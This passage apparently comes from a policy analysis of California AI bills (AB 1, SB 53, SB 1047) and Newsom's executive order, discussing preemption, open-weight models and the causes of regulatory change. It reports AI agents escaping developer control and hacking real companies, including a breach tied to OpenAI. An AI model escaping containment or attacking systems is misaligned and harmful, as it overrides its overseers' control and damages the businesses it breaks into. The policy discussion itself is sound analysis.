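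The main argument for preemption is that developers shouldn't face a patchwork of different state laws. So far the differences have been mild because New York and Illinois copied California's list of reportable incidents, but AB 1 would widen them. Duties based on California's 2025 definitions take effect in both states on January 1, 2027, just as California considers replacing those definitions. Under AB 1, a developer whose agent escaped but hurt nobody would have to report it to California within 24 hours, but might have nothing to report in New York or Illinois.

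For reporting alone, this is a small burden, because a developer can write one report to the strictest standard and send it to everyone. Emergency orders are a more serious problem. If California orders a developer in San Francisco to stop training a model or switch it off, customers in Texas lose it too, although they never voted for the officials who made the decision. A single federal authority would be better placed to make these decisions. That is a good argument for passing a strong federal law, but not for blocking state laws before Congress has a replacement ready. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum.

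Developers who publish their models' weights have a different objection, which is that they could not comply with a shutdown rule that covered copies other people had downloaded. The final version of SB 1047 avoided this problem by limiting the duty to copies under the developer's control, and AB 1 would need a similar limit to allow open release.

The lower computing threshold would also cover more open models. Meta trained Llama 3.1, released for download in 2024, with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. AB 1 would cover a new open model trained with that much computing power, but SB 53 would not. Legislators could reasonably require its developer to test for dangerous abilities before publishing the weights. A start-up or university that adapts somebody else's open model is less able to run those tests, so the bill should state whether the original developer or the organization adapting the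 model is responsible for them.

### What drove the change

Reports filed under SB 53 seem to have had very little to do with the attempt to set binding standards. Bauer-Kahan's office says it is unclear whether any incident of the past year met the threshold for a report, and that the public knows about the escapes largely because companies chose to disclose them. The state's first summary of incidents was not yet due when Newsom ordered the review or when Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1. The Office of Emergency Services may have received confidential reports and passed on what it learned when it was consulted on the November report. But none of the official reasons for the executive order depends on a report that only the state had seen.

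SB 53 contributed in another way. Because it had created a reporting duty, legislators could ask in August whether that duty had covered the worst incident so far, and an official had to answer that it had not. They could then propose new wording for the definition that had failed, rather than argue about whether California needed a reporting law at all. The order's fourth question and AB 1's wider list of incidents both come directly from that failure.

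Disclosure by companies was the most important cause. Newsom signed the executive order 59 days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach. In the order, he cites the hacking by AI agents as a reason for acting and asks for a definition that covers it. The press spread the news and kept asking why the law had not applied, but relied mostly on what the companies had published.

This is an unreliable way to make policy. If the agents had broken into a small business that couldn't recognise an AI attack, OpenAI might have been the only one to know what happened.

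Warnings from inside the industry came next. The incidents had given reasons for better containment, wider reporting and on-site evaluators, but little evidence about RSI. The November report's proposed cap and SB 27 were influenced more by the warnings, which came from people such as the researcher who resigned from Anthropic and from executives who called for a slower pace. These were public statements rather than complaints under SB 53's whistleblower protections, so they are not evidence that those protections work.

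Elections probably affected the timing. Kuang describes Newsom as a likely presidential contender in 2028, and Newsom attacks President Trump in his AI announcements as much as he explains the policy. Becerra also had a reason to promise quick action before taking office. Newsom was already a plausible candidate for president when he vetoed SB 1047, so ambition can't explain why he changed his mind. Between the veto and the order, AI agents attacked real companies and the public became alarmed.

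Most of the ideas predated the incidents. The kill switch and the outside audits were in SB 1047, and the legislature was considering AB 1405 a year before the breach. Wiener told CalMatters that the risks had become "so much more tangible" than in 2024. Legislators already had drafts to work from when the public learned of a failure, as with the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962.
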